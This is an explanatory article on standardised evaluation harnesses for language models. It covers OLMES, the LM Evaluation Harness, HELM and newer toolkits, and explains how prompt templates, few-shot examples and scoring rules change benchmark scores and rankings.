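# Standardised evaluation harnesses for language models: how fixed prompts, examples and scoring rules make benchmark scores comparable

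## Why one model gets different scores on the same benchmark

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare training methods. The score depends on the model, but also on how the evaluator words each question, which solved examples come before it, and how a program reads the answer. An evaluation harness is software that turns a benchmark's questions into prompts, runs a model on them and computes the score. An evaluation standard is a written set of choices about prompts, examples and scoring that any harness can implement, so that teams who follow it measure the same way.

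Without a common standard, published scores for one model can differ widely. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, found three scores for Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions from 2018. The report on a rival model, Falcon, gives 54.9. Mistral-7B's own developers, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), reported 55.5 in *Mistral 7B*, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by the company Hugging Face, listed 60.0. Under OLMES, the standard that Gu and colleagues proposed, Mistral-7B scores 78.6.

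The table gives their figures for four models. The number in a model's name is how many billions of parameters, or adjustable numbers, it has. Llama is Meta's family of models, and OLMo is a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). A model card is the short data sheet released with a model.

| Where the score appeared | Solved examples in the prompt | Prompt lists the answer options | Mistral-7B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
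|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | no | 60.0 | 53.1 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | no | – | 45.9 | 49.4 | – |
| *Mistral 7B* | 0 | unclear | 55.5 | 43.2 | 48.8 | – |
| Falcon report | 0 | no | 54.9 | 45.9 | 49.4 | – |
| OLMo paper | 0 | no | – | 48.5 | – | – |
| Llama 3 model card | 25 | yes | – | 53.7 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| OLMES | 5 | tries both, keeps the higher score | 78.6 | 54.2 | 67.3 | 79.3 |

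Mistral-7B's highest and lowest scores are almost 24 points apart, too large a gap to be explained by chance. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions, so a score near 60 has a standard error (the expected chance error from using a limited number of questions) of about 1.4 points.

The ranking of models is no more reliable than their scores. Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B score almost the same on the leaderboard, at 59.4 and 60.2, but are 11 points apart in Meta's model card, at 67.6 and 78.6. Both sources used 25 solved examples and report the result as "25-shot ARC-Challenge", but Meta's prompt lists the answer options and the leaderboard's does not. Gu and colleagues ran the models both ways with the same five examples. Listing the options raised Llama2-13B from 56.2 to 67.3, Llama3-8B from 57.1 to 79.3 and Mistral-7B from 59.6 to 78.6, so this choice accounts for most of the disagreement in the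 table.

Running every model through one setup removes the worst of the problem, but the measured gap between two models still depends on which setup is used. Jiang and colleagues re-ran the Llama models in their own pipeline and found Mistral-7B 6.7 points ahead of Llama2-13B. The lead is 0.6 points on the leaderboard and 11.3 under OLMES, each of which also used the same setup for both models.

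Later models' scores also depend on the test settings. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that the Italian model EngGPT2-16B scored 71.0 on ARC-Challenge with reasoning switched off and 87.2 when it wrote out its reasoning first. In the same test, LLaMAntino-3-ANITA-8B trailed Velvet-14B by 20 points without reasoning and led by about one point with it. The two settings also use different rules for finding the answer in the model's output, so reasoning may not explain all of the change.

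### How a language model answers a question

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these step by step gives the probability of a whole answer. If q is the prompt and the answer a consists of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, then

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

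A harness can use these numbers to compute the probability of each candidate answer and take the most probable one as the model's choice, without generating any text. Or it can use them to generate text one token at a time and then search that text for an answer.

A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to continue text. Given a bare exam question, it may well continue with another, because exam questions often follow one another in real documents. Instruction-tuned models have been trained further to treat the prompt as a request and respond to it.

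Few-shot prompting is the usual way to get a base model to do a task. The evaluator puts a few solved questions, called few-shot examples or shots, before the test question, so that the most natural continuation is an answer in the same form. "25-shot" means 25 examples and "zero-shot" means none. The model's parameters do not change. OpenAI's 2020 paper on its model GPT-3 made the technique popular.

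### One question, from dataset to score

One ARC-Challenge question concerns a boat. A river current pushes it north, the wind blows on its sails, and it travels northeast. In which direction does the wind push? The dataset holds the question, the answer options and the correct answer, which is east. Before that entry can contribute to a percentage, an evaluator has to settle seven things:

1. The prompt template is the fixed text and punctuation around the question, and OLMES puts "Question:" before it and "Answer:" after it where other teams write "Q:".
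2. The few-shot examples can vary in number, content and order; OLMES uses five that its developers picked by hand, including one on fridge magnets and one on folds in rock.
3. The formulation is either multiple-choice, where the prompt lists the options and the harness compares the probabilities of their letters, or completion, where the prompt omits them and the harness compares the probability of "east" with that of each other answer.
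4. Decoding matters when the model writes its answer out, because the harness can always take the most probable next token or draw tokens at random, and must stop somewhere.
5. Answer extraction is the rule that finds the final answer in such a text, for instance by looking for the words "the answer is".
6. Scoring turns the result into right or wrong, and in the completion formulation it usually includes probability normalisation, a correction that keeps long or unusual answers from losing merely because they are long or unusual.
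7. Averaging combines the marks for all the questions into one number.

Together, these choices make up the setup behind a score. Even the last of them, how to average the results, is disputed. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects of unequal size. A micro average gives every question the same weight, and a macro average gives every subject the same weight. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call the micro average correct because MMLU's official script computes it. OLMES prescribes the macro average as more representative of the range of fields. Biderman and colleagues put the difference at several percentage points, but it never exceeds 1.6 points in the 15 models that Gu and colleagues compared. Either choice is defensible, but two teams that get identical answers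 from the same model can publish different scores if they average them differently.

### The two problems behind OLMES

Gu and colleagues started from two complaints, the first about how scores are reported. The easiest way for a team to compare a new model with older ones is to copy the older scores from earlier papers. That comparison is sound only if those papers describe their whole setup and the new team follows it, and often the descriptions are too incomplete to follow. For example, nobody outside Mistral AI can be sure whether the prompt that produced the 55.5 in the table above listed the answer options.

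Biderman and colleagues, who develop the widely used open toolkit LM Evaluation Harness, attribute the differences partly to the age of some benchmarks. ARC dates from 2018, two years before few-shot prompting became common, so it came with no official procedure for prompting a model. Each team had to write its own, and later papers often cite the setup of an earlier paper that gave neither code nor full details. Biderman and colleagues also note that developers use evaluations as advertising, which gives them a reason to choose prompts that raise their model's score.

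Copying scores from other reports remains common. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open models published from 2020 onwards. Of these, 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores, and only 8, including the Mistral 7B paper, re-ran the rival models under one setup. Language models classified the reports and no human has checked the results, so the exact counts may be off. The Falcon report may be an older example of copying, since its figures for both Llama 2 models match Meta's to the decimal.

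Scores copied from other sources can disagree badly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for the later stages of training, includes a comparison table compiled from public sources, with notes on where they conflict. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scores 58.29 on Multi-Challenge, a test of long conversations, in a report by NVIDIA, but 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. Qwen3.5-122B scores 92.92, 90.36 and 89.48 in three reports on AIME 25, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The AIME 25 spread amounts to about one problem and could easily be luck, but the 13-point gap on Multi-Challenge is harder to put down to chance.

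In a larger survey, *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) sorted about 102,000 published results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 96.5% of these, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, most often the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the decoding is. This figure probably overstates the problem somewhat, because scores computed from answer probabilities don't use a temperature. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. Some of those 94 differences may be due to chance, which the 5% threshold doesn't account for.

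The second complaint is about existing standards. By 2024, at least two prominent projects, the Open LLM Leaderboard and Stanford University's HELM benchmark suite, had tried to run many models in one way. Each was internally consistent, but according to Gu and colleagues, their designers had not justified their choices, and most model developers kept using their own setups. A developer who sees 25 examples used for one task, 10 for another and 5 for a third, with no explanation, has little reason to do the same. OLMES therefore gives a reason for each choice, based on earlier studies or a new experiment.

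A lack of good reasons for a neutral setup may not have been the main obstacle to its adoption. If developers choose setups partly because they make their models look better, a better argument for a neutral one will not sway them much. Biderman and colleagues found it harder to influence people who train models than people who evaluate them, and they give priority to the trainers' common practice when setting their toolkit's defaults. Reuel and colleagues regard inconsistent reporting as a coordination problem, which one more standard cannot solve by itself. According to Ai2's announcement of *olmo-eval* (2026), OLMES became the basis for evaluating the institute's own open models, from Olmo to Tulu, but an organisation's use of its own standard is weak evidence that others find the reasons for it persuasive.

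### What OLMES covers

Six researchers at Ai2 introduced the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard (OLMES) in 2024, and Gu and colleagues published the conference version in April 2025. They wanted a standard that specifies every step from dataset to score, costs little enough to run routinely, explains its choices, and makes all prompts and code public. To limit costs, OLMES usually draws a fixed sample of 1,000 questions from benchmarks with more than 1,500, because the researchers expected differences in prompt format to matter far more than the extra precision. It keeps all the questions in MMLU, however.

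The first version of the standard covers ten multiple-choice tasks. ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA test science, while CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa and WinoGrande test different kinds of common sense. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and MMLU covers 57 subjects. Gu and colleagues chose multiple-choice tasks because harder tasks, such as coding or solving mathematics problems, give little useful signal about small or partly trained base models. They developed the standard on 15 base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, from Pythia-1B to Llama3-70B, and later published scores for 40 models.

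OLMES tests 15 models of widely different sizes because developers need scores both while a model is still weak, to check that training is on course, and when it is finished. Weak and finished models need different question formulations. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models do little better than guessing when the prompt lists the options, but score well above chance when it does not. OLMES therefore runs both formulations and keeps the better result.

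The 2024 standard did not cover answers that a model writes out or conversations with instruction-tuned models. Ai2's similarly named software, the *Open Language Model Evaluation System (OLMES)*, has a broader scope and runs a range of tasks on both base and instruction-tuned models. In June 2026 Ai2 released a successor, olmo-eval, which builds on the standard and adds tests in which a model uses tools or works over several turns.

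## How toolkits put a fixed setup into code

Two programmers can turn the same written standard into code and still get different scores, so most teams use a shared harness, such as the LM Evaluation Harness from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. Its current version includes more than 60 benchmarks with hundreds of subtasks.

### From a task file to a score

Each benchmark in the harness has a task file, a short text file that holds most of the setup. Biderman and colleagues give the file for ARC-Challenge in the completion formulation. It is only three lines long, because it inherits everything except its name and its questions from the file for ARC-Easy. Together the two files set the following fields:

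| Field | What it controls | Value for ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| `dataset_name`, `test_split` | the questions | the test questions of ARC-Challenge |
| `doc_to_text` | the prompt template | "Question:", the question, a new line, "Answer:" |
| `doc_to_choice` | the texts to compare | the answer texts |
| `doc_to_target` | the correct answer | its position among the options |
| `output_type` | the kind of request to the model | `multiple_choice` |
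| `metric_list` | scoring and averaging | accuracy, averaged over questions |
| `version` | the edition of the task | 1.0 |

To get the multiple-choice formulation instead, a user edits two of these lines. The prompt template gains the list of options, and the texts to compare become the letters A to D. (The name `multiple_choice` in the table only means that the harness picks one answer from a fixed set, which it does in both formulations.)

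When a user starts a run, the harness fills in the template for every question and sends the model a request. Some requests are for the probability of a given text. For these, the harness feeds in the prompt and a candidate answer together, and the model computes next-token probabilities at every position in a single pass. The harness then adds the logarithms of the probabilities for the answer's tokens, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

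A harness may need four passes through the model to score four written-out answers, but it needs only one to score four letters, because each letter is a single token and all four probabilities are in the same next-token list. A variant of this request scores a whole document with no prompt, which measures how well the model predicts ordinary text.

The other main type of request has the model generate text until it reaches a stopping point. The guide *your first task*, from the harness's documentation, includes a sample file for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The file sets the model to stop at the first blank line and always take the most probable token. Many commercial models can only be tested this way because their interfaces do not return the probabilities that the other requests need.

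Small programs called filters then extract the answer from the generated text. A metric scores each answer, and the harness averages the scores and adds a standard error by default. With the `--log_samples` option, it also saves every output and its score, so another researcher can re-score the answers under a different rule without running the model again.

Some decisions are made in the toolkit's own code rather than in the task file. Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, often treat "east" and " east" with a leading space as different tokens. If the prompt ends in a space and the answer starts without one, the resulting token sequence may be one that was rare in the model's training data. The LM Evaluation Harness moves that space from the end of the prompt to the start of the answer. Few papers would mention a detail like this, which is one reason Biderman and colleagues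 recommend publishing the evaluation code as well as the prompts.

### What a task name stands for

Once a setup is in code, a short name can stand for all of it. In the OLMES toolkit, `arc_challenge::olmes` means ARC-Challenge under the OLMES standard. Gu and colleagues define that standard in detail, including the questions and examples to use, the rule for choosing between the two formulations, and even a space before each option letter.

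A task name in the LM Evaluation Harness can specify less of the setup. The ARC-Challenge file above does not set the number of solved examples, so the user chooses it. Biderman and colleagues used none in their own comparison, while the Open LLM Leaderboard used 25. If a user asks for examples, the harness takes them from the part of the dataset that the file reserves for them. If the file names no such part, the harness uses the training questions if there are any, then the validation questions, and as a last resort the other test questions.

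The file includes a version number because task files change. According to Biderman and colleagues, naming the task and the harness version has become an informal reporting standard. This still leaves out the backend, the software that runs the model. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a user's report on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 with one backend of the LM Evaluation Harness and 0.070 with another, because the two handled tokens and text generation in incompatible ways. A gap that large is easy to spot, but the same kind of fault could shift a score by two points without many users noticing.

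### Three versions of MMLU

The best-known case of different setups sharing a benchmark's name came in 2023, when users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's original LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face ran the leaderboard with the LM Evaluation Harness, while Meta had adapted code from the Berkeley researchers who created MMLU. To find the cause, Hugging Face ran eight models through both programs and a third, from Stanford's HELM, and described the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*. The scores below are percentages, and guessing would give 25.

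| Model | Original MMLU code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B scores almost 15 points lower in the harness and drops from first place to second, behind Falcon-40B. The three weakest models score 6 to 10 points higher.

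All three programs put five solved examples in the prompt and listed the answer options, but the surrounding wording differed slightly. The original code and HELM opened with a line naming the subject. The harness omitted that line and added "Choices:" before the options. Unlike the original code, HELM and the harness put "Question:" before the question.

The scoring rules differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if some other word was more probable than all four. HELM had the model generate an answer and marked it right only if it was the correct letter. The harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, each made up of the letter and the full text of the option. Each probability depends on every word of the option, so an answer's length and phrasing can outweigh the probability of its letter.

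HELM and the original code never differ by more than 2.4 points in the table, even though HELM's rule is stricter. Scoring whole answers therefore probably caused most of the gap, though the harness's prompt was different too. In a cleaner test, Biderman and colleagues later kept the MMLU prompt the same and changed only the scored text, from the answer's letter to its wording. Mistral-7B fell from 58.6 to 48.3 and the larger Mixtral-8x7B from 67.1 to 59.7, while Falcon-7B rose from 25.4 to 29.1. As in 2023, the scores of strong models fell while those of weak models rose. The two comparisons don't match exactly, because the later test used no solved examples and scored the wording without the letter.

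There may also have been an ordinary bug. In a leaderboard forum thread titled *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user said that Hugging Face was running an old version of the harness with a tokenisation problem, and that a later version would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average.

Volunteers then rewrote the harness's MMLU task to follow the original code, and Hugging Face began re-running every model on the leaderboard. The rewrite made the harness's scores match published ones, but "MMLU in the LM Evaluation Harness" now referred to two different tests. Zhao and colleagues cite a later report that the LM Evaluation Harness and another harness, OpenCompass, give the same model different MMLU scores, again because their prompts and scoring differ.

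### How much each toolkit decides

The developers of the LM Evaluation Harness set defaults for how to run each benchmark, but deliberately take no position on which benchmarks matter. The defaults follow common practice among people who train models. Where there is none, the developers use an official implementation if a clear one exists, then whatever people who evaluate models agree on, and finally their own preference among the common options. These defaults are based more on common practice than on argument, unlike those of OLMES.

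Users can override any default. For example, adding `@mcqa` to a task's name on the command line changes its prompt format, according to the documentation page *Concepts & Architecture*. This makes the harness well suited to studying the effect of prompts, but two teams can both use it and still produce scores that are not comparable.

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) leaves fewer choices to its users. Its developers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) choose the benchmarks as well as the prompts, and they cap most tests at 1,000 questions to save computation. One reason they gave for publishing a separate MMLU ranking in 2024 was that model developers had been reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompting. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) uses one simple prompt style for all models and makes every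 prompt and prediction public, so outsiders can check a suspicious score question by question.

The Open LLM Leaderboard turned the flexible harness into a fixed test. Hugging Face chose the benchmarks and the number of examples, and developers only submitted models. About 300,000 people a month were using it by the time Hugging Face announced a second version in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. The company replaced the old benchmarks because models had reached the human baseline on several of them and some newer models showed signs of having seen the questions in training. A shared setup stops evaluators from choosing flattering prompts, but developers can still fit a model to it. Biderman and colleagues report that some developers fine-tuned models to suit the leaderboard's format, down to the separator tokens in a particular version of the harness.

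Hugging Face also has a harness of its own, LightEval, which lets users write the number of solved examples into the task name.

The OLMES toolkit fixes the whole setup for the ten multiple-choice tasks in the OLMES standard. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's report on its OLMo 2 models, describes how the toolkit's developers apply the same principles to other tasks, with exceptions. Tasks with written answers normally get five hand-picked examples, but BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, keeps its original three worked examples, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, keeps its original five. Keeping a benchmark's own examples makes the scores easier to compare with other people's but makes setups within the toolkit less uniform.

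### What most harnesses lack

These toolkits belong to a crowded field. Zhao and colleagues studied 57 evaluation harnesses as pieces of software, including some for images and other kinds of machine learning. They started from a curated list of tools and searched the code-sharing site GitHub for more, keeping projects with at least 500 stars (users' bookmarks) and some activity in the past year. Two of the researchers read the documentation of all 57, ran parts of the software where it was unclear, and recorded which of 34 functions each harness supports. They then grouped harnesses with similar functions into four types:

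| Type | Share of the 57 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised benchmark suites | 40.4% | run models through fixed collections of published tests |
| Narrow metric libraries | 21.1% | compute a score from outputs that the user already has |
| Task-specific probes | 21.1% | test one ability, such as writing code or finding documents |
| Full-stack platforms | 17.5% | cover everything from batch tests to monitoring models in use |

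Of the 57 harnesses, 96.5% can average scores, but only 22.8% can calculate how uncertain an average is. The LM Evaluation Harness, which reports standard errors by default, is in that minority. Five harnesses can warn a developer that a model's score has fallen since the last run, and twelve offer a ready-made container, which packages the harness with all the software it needs. Without a container, two users can install the same harness but get different versions of that software.

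The researchers also collected 19,638 problem reports and requests from GitHub. They had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sort them by cause, after checking its judgement against 377 that they had labelled by hand. Missing features account for 24.3% of the 16,560 relevant reports, poor documentation for 20.3% and missing checks on inputs or outputs for 17.2%. Scoring errors account for only 8.3%, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main burden is getting evaluations to run at all.

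That last figure may be too reassuring. Users report the errors they notice, but a scoring error usually produces a plausible number. In one harness, an image recognition metric meant to measure the overlap between two regions computed a different quantity, and the error went unnoticed until a user compared the metric with another program. In the LM Evaluation Harness, a faulty metric gave LLaMA-3.1-8B nearly perfect marks for summarising long documents, and a user found the fault only by checking against published results. A shared harness spreads such a mistake to everyone who uses it, so their scores remain consistent with one another even though they are all wrong.

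### Separating the test from the way it runs

Ai2 built its newer toolkit, olmo-eval, for developers who test a model repeatedly during training. It separates the definition of a benchmark, called a task, from the settings for running the model, called a harness (a narrower sense of the word than usual). The task contains the questions and the scoring rule. The run settings determine where the model runs, which tools it may use and whether it works inside a sealed container. A developer can therefore give a model the same questions with and without a search tool while keeping the scoring rule unchanged.

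The toolkit gives each changed setup its own name. In `arc_challenge:mc:3shot`, `mc` selects the multiple-choice formulation and `3shot` selects three solved examples. In one of Ai2's code samples, the `3shot` variant also fixes the random seed, the number that determines which examples the program draws, so that the next run uses the same ones. Using three examples departs from OLMES; the toolkit allows this but shows it in the name.

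olmo-eval's larger addition is its analysis of the scores. It gives each score a standard error and a minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest difference the test can reliably distinguish from noise. It also compares the answers of two checkpoints, or saved stages of a model, question by question. If accuracy on 1,000 questions rises from 60.0% to 60.5%, the newer checkpoint may have gained five correct answers and lost none, or gained 105 and lost 100. The first case looks much more like a small real improvement, and in the second a developer would want to know what the model has lost.

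### A common format for results

These toolkits save their results differently, so comparing scores across them takes much manual work. In February 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from several institutions, launched Every Eval Ever, a shared file format with a public database. It does not run tests or prescribe a setup. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe a record with separate blocks for who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and what the score means. An optional second file holds the individual prompts and answers. Converters translate output into this format from HELM, the LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect AI, a harness from the UK's AI Security Institute.

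By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models, translated from 31 formats. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that repeating those runs would cost up to $370,000, not counting expensive cases such as reasoning models and agents. The designers accept incomplete records because a strict format would have excluded most existing results, so many details are missing. When Batzner and colleagues gave each format equal weight, only 23% of records stated the temperature. When two records conflict, as with the LLaMA scores on MMLU, the database keeps both.

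A common format can also prevent false comparisons. To calculate perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, a program divides the total prediction error by the text's length and takes the exponential of the result. Some programs count length in tokens and others in words. The same Llama-2-7B predictions on the same text give a perplexity of 5.47 with tokens and 8.79 with words. If the record names the unit, readers will not mistake this gap for a difference between models.

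Batzner and colleagues also used the format to check whether old results can be repeated. They re-ran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the scores for each question with Stanford's official records. Most results agreed well. On one benchmark, the same HELM instructions selected entirely different questions because newer data-processing software put the rows in another order. On another, the official answers from the model Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the new run produced text and a low but positive score. The blanks came from the way the model had been served, but the official records contain too little detail about this to identify the exact fault.

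## Prompt templates and few-shot examples: how far they move scores and how they are fixed

Even with the same question and scoring rule, two evaluators may punctuate the prompt differently or put different solved examples before the question. In experiments on models released between 2019 and 2024, such choices often changed a score by 5 or 10 points and occasionally by more than 50, and a choice that helped one model could hurt another.

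### How FormatSpread compares templates

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a program that isolates the effect of layout by changing a template's punctuation, spacing and numbering but keeping its words. It treats a template as a series of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A string such as a line break joins the fields. Each item in a list of options also has a numbering style (letters, digits or Roman numerals) and a wrapper, so the first option might be labelled "(A)", "[A]" or "I.".

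Two templates are equivalent if they have the same fields in the same order with the same descriptors, and differ only in capitalisation, separators, spacing and numbering. A template with "Passage:" and "Answer:" is equivalent to one with "PASSAGE -" and "ANSWER -", but not to one with "Text:" and "Answer:", because a new word might change the meaning. Further rules exclude unnatural layouts, such as a line break inside a field when the fields themselves share a line. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the program updates the instructions to match.

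Sclar and colleagues measure sensitivity by the spread, which is the accuracy of the best template minus that of the worst:

spread = max acc(pᵢ) − min acc(pᵢ), over the templates p₁ to pₙ

Computing the spread exactly for 320 templates and 2,500 questions takes 800,000 model answers. FormatSpread instead estimates it from a fixed number of answers, using Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over each template's accuracy. In each round it draws one random value from every distribution, picks the template with the highest draw, tests it on a small batch of new questions, and updates that template's distribution with the result. Promising templates get more questions, but templates about which little is known can still be picked. FormatSpread uses half of its answers to find the best template and the other half to find the worst, by picking the lowest draw instead. With 5%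 of the 800,000 answers, its estimate comes within 2 points of the true spread.

Accuracy varies too erratically between similar templates for a simpler search that starts from one template and keeps making small improvements. Sclar and colleagues made two single changes to a template in a row and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, which is what we would expect if the three accuracies were in random order.

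### How large the spreads are

Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 models of three sizes, two Falcon models and GPT-3.5 on 19 multiple-choice and 34 classification tasks, keeping the solved examples and their order fixed. With ten random templates per task, the median spread in scores was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. The headline figure of 76 points is the largest spread they found for LLaMA-2-13B.

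The spread can widen but not narrow as an evaluator tries more templates, so these figures depend on the number tried. Going from ten templates to twenty would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of tasks. With 320 templates and one solved example, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, higher than the better-known figure of 76. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2, but its scores came from matching the text it wrote, because OpenAI did not provide the full probabilities.

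A spread also describes only the highest and lowest scores. An evaluator who picks one reasonable template cares more about how far a typical template's score is from the average. When Sclar and colleagues ran 500 templates on each of 30 tasks, the median standard deviation was about 4 points, which is still larger than many of the differences developers report between models.

A single character in a template can change accuracy greatly. On a task that asks the model to sort passages into four types of stereotype, accuracy was 4.3% with a colon after "passage" and "answer" and 82.6% without the colons, where random guessing would give 25%. Those scores come from ranking the probabilities of the valid answers. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked whether the model's written output began with the right answer, the template with colons did better, at 61.2% against 33.2% without them, so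 the effect of a template partly depends on the scoring rule. Jumps of this size are rare. Only 11% of single changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more under probability ranking, and 24% did so under text matching.

### A good template for one model may be a bad one for another

The better of two templates for one model is often the worse one for another, so using the same template for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison. Sclar and colleagues checked how often the template that scored higher with one model also scored higher with a second. Chance alone would give 50% of template pairs. The result was 57.5% for LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, 55.9% for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, and only 61.1% even for Falcon-7B and its own instruction-tuned version.

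Chance explains only some of this disagreement. Many templates are almost equally good, so a few questions can decide which comes out ahead. But if one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B leads by at least 2 points under one template, there is a 14% probability that the other model leads by at least 2 points under another template. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

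The model-setup interaction is the part of a setup's effect that differs from model to model. Fixing the template does not remove it. Everyone who uses that template will get the same ranking, but another fixed template might give a different one. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report a range of scores over several templates. They accept a single template for someone building a product who only needs a prompt that works.

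In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) tested formats that developers use every day: plain text, Markdown, and the data formats YAML and JSON. The double colons and odd dashes in the experiments above can look contrived by comparison. They changed only the structure of each prompt, not its content. The table shows the best and worst format for three of their four models on MMLU and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

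| Model | MMLU, best | MMLU, worst | HumanEval, best | HumanEval, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.7 (JSON) | 50.0 (Markdown) | 59.8 (JSON) | 40.2 (plain text) |
| GPT-4, 32k version | 81.3 (Markdown) | 77.8 (JSON) | 76.2 (plain text) | 22.0 (JSON) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.2 (Markdown) | 73.9 (JSON) | 86.6 (Markdown) | 82.9 (plain text) |

On MMLU, JSON is the best format for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the worst for both GPT-4 models. GPT-4 Turbo leads GPT-3.5 Turbo by 14 points if both get JSON and by 31 if both get Markdown. On HumanEval, the choice of format reverses the ranking. The 32k version of GPT-4 is 36 points ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo with plain text and 38 points behind it with JSON. The GPT-4 model's score fell to 22.0 with JSON probably because it returned its code in a form that the marking program could not run, rather than because it programs worse when it reads JSON.

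He and colleagues also counted how often a model gave identical responses to the same MMLU question in two formats. For the GPT-3.5 models, only 16% of responses were the same in Markdown and JSON. Some of the other responses probably differed only in wording and not in the chosen option, because even two unrelated sets of answers that were right 50% and 60% of the time would both be right on about 30% of the questions.

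### How solved examples bias the answer

Few-shot examples can also bias a model toward certain answers, whatever the question. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 and GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). One of their tests used SST-2, in which the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They drew ten sets of four labelled sentences and ran the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with each set in every possible order. Reordering the examples could change accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

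They traced this instability to a few simple biases. GPT-3 tended to repeat the most frequent label in the examples, and also labels near the end of the prompt. The second bias could outweigh the first. After three positive examples and then one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative, although half were positive. It also tended to answer with words that are common in ordinary text. On DBPedia, where the task is to sort texts into 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

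Adding an example to a prompt can lower a model's score. On DBPedia, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues found that such drops occur because the model often repeats the label of the single example in the prompt.

They correct for the bias by measuring it and dividing it out. The evaluator puts "N/A" where the test review would go. An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but after one pair of examples GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. For each real review, the evaluator divides each label's probability by that label's probability for "N/A" and picks the label with the larger result. If GPT-3 gives a review 55% for "Positive" and 45% for "Negative", the corrected values are 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18, so the answer changes to "Negative". This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and usually made scores more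 stable.

The order of the examples still mattered after this correction. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, applied it to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and found higher accuracy but still large differences between orders. They also tested whether good orders transfer between models, using all 24 orders of four SST-2 examples. One order gave 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. Between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3, the rank correlation of the orders was 0.05, so an evaluator could infer almost nothing about the best order for one from the best order for the other. Label patterns, such as two positives followed by two negatives, transferred no better.

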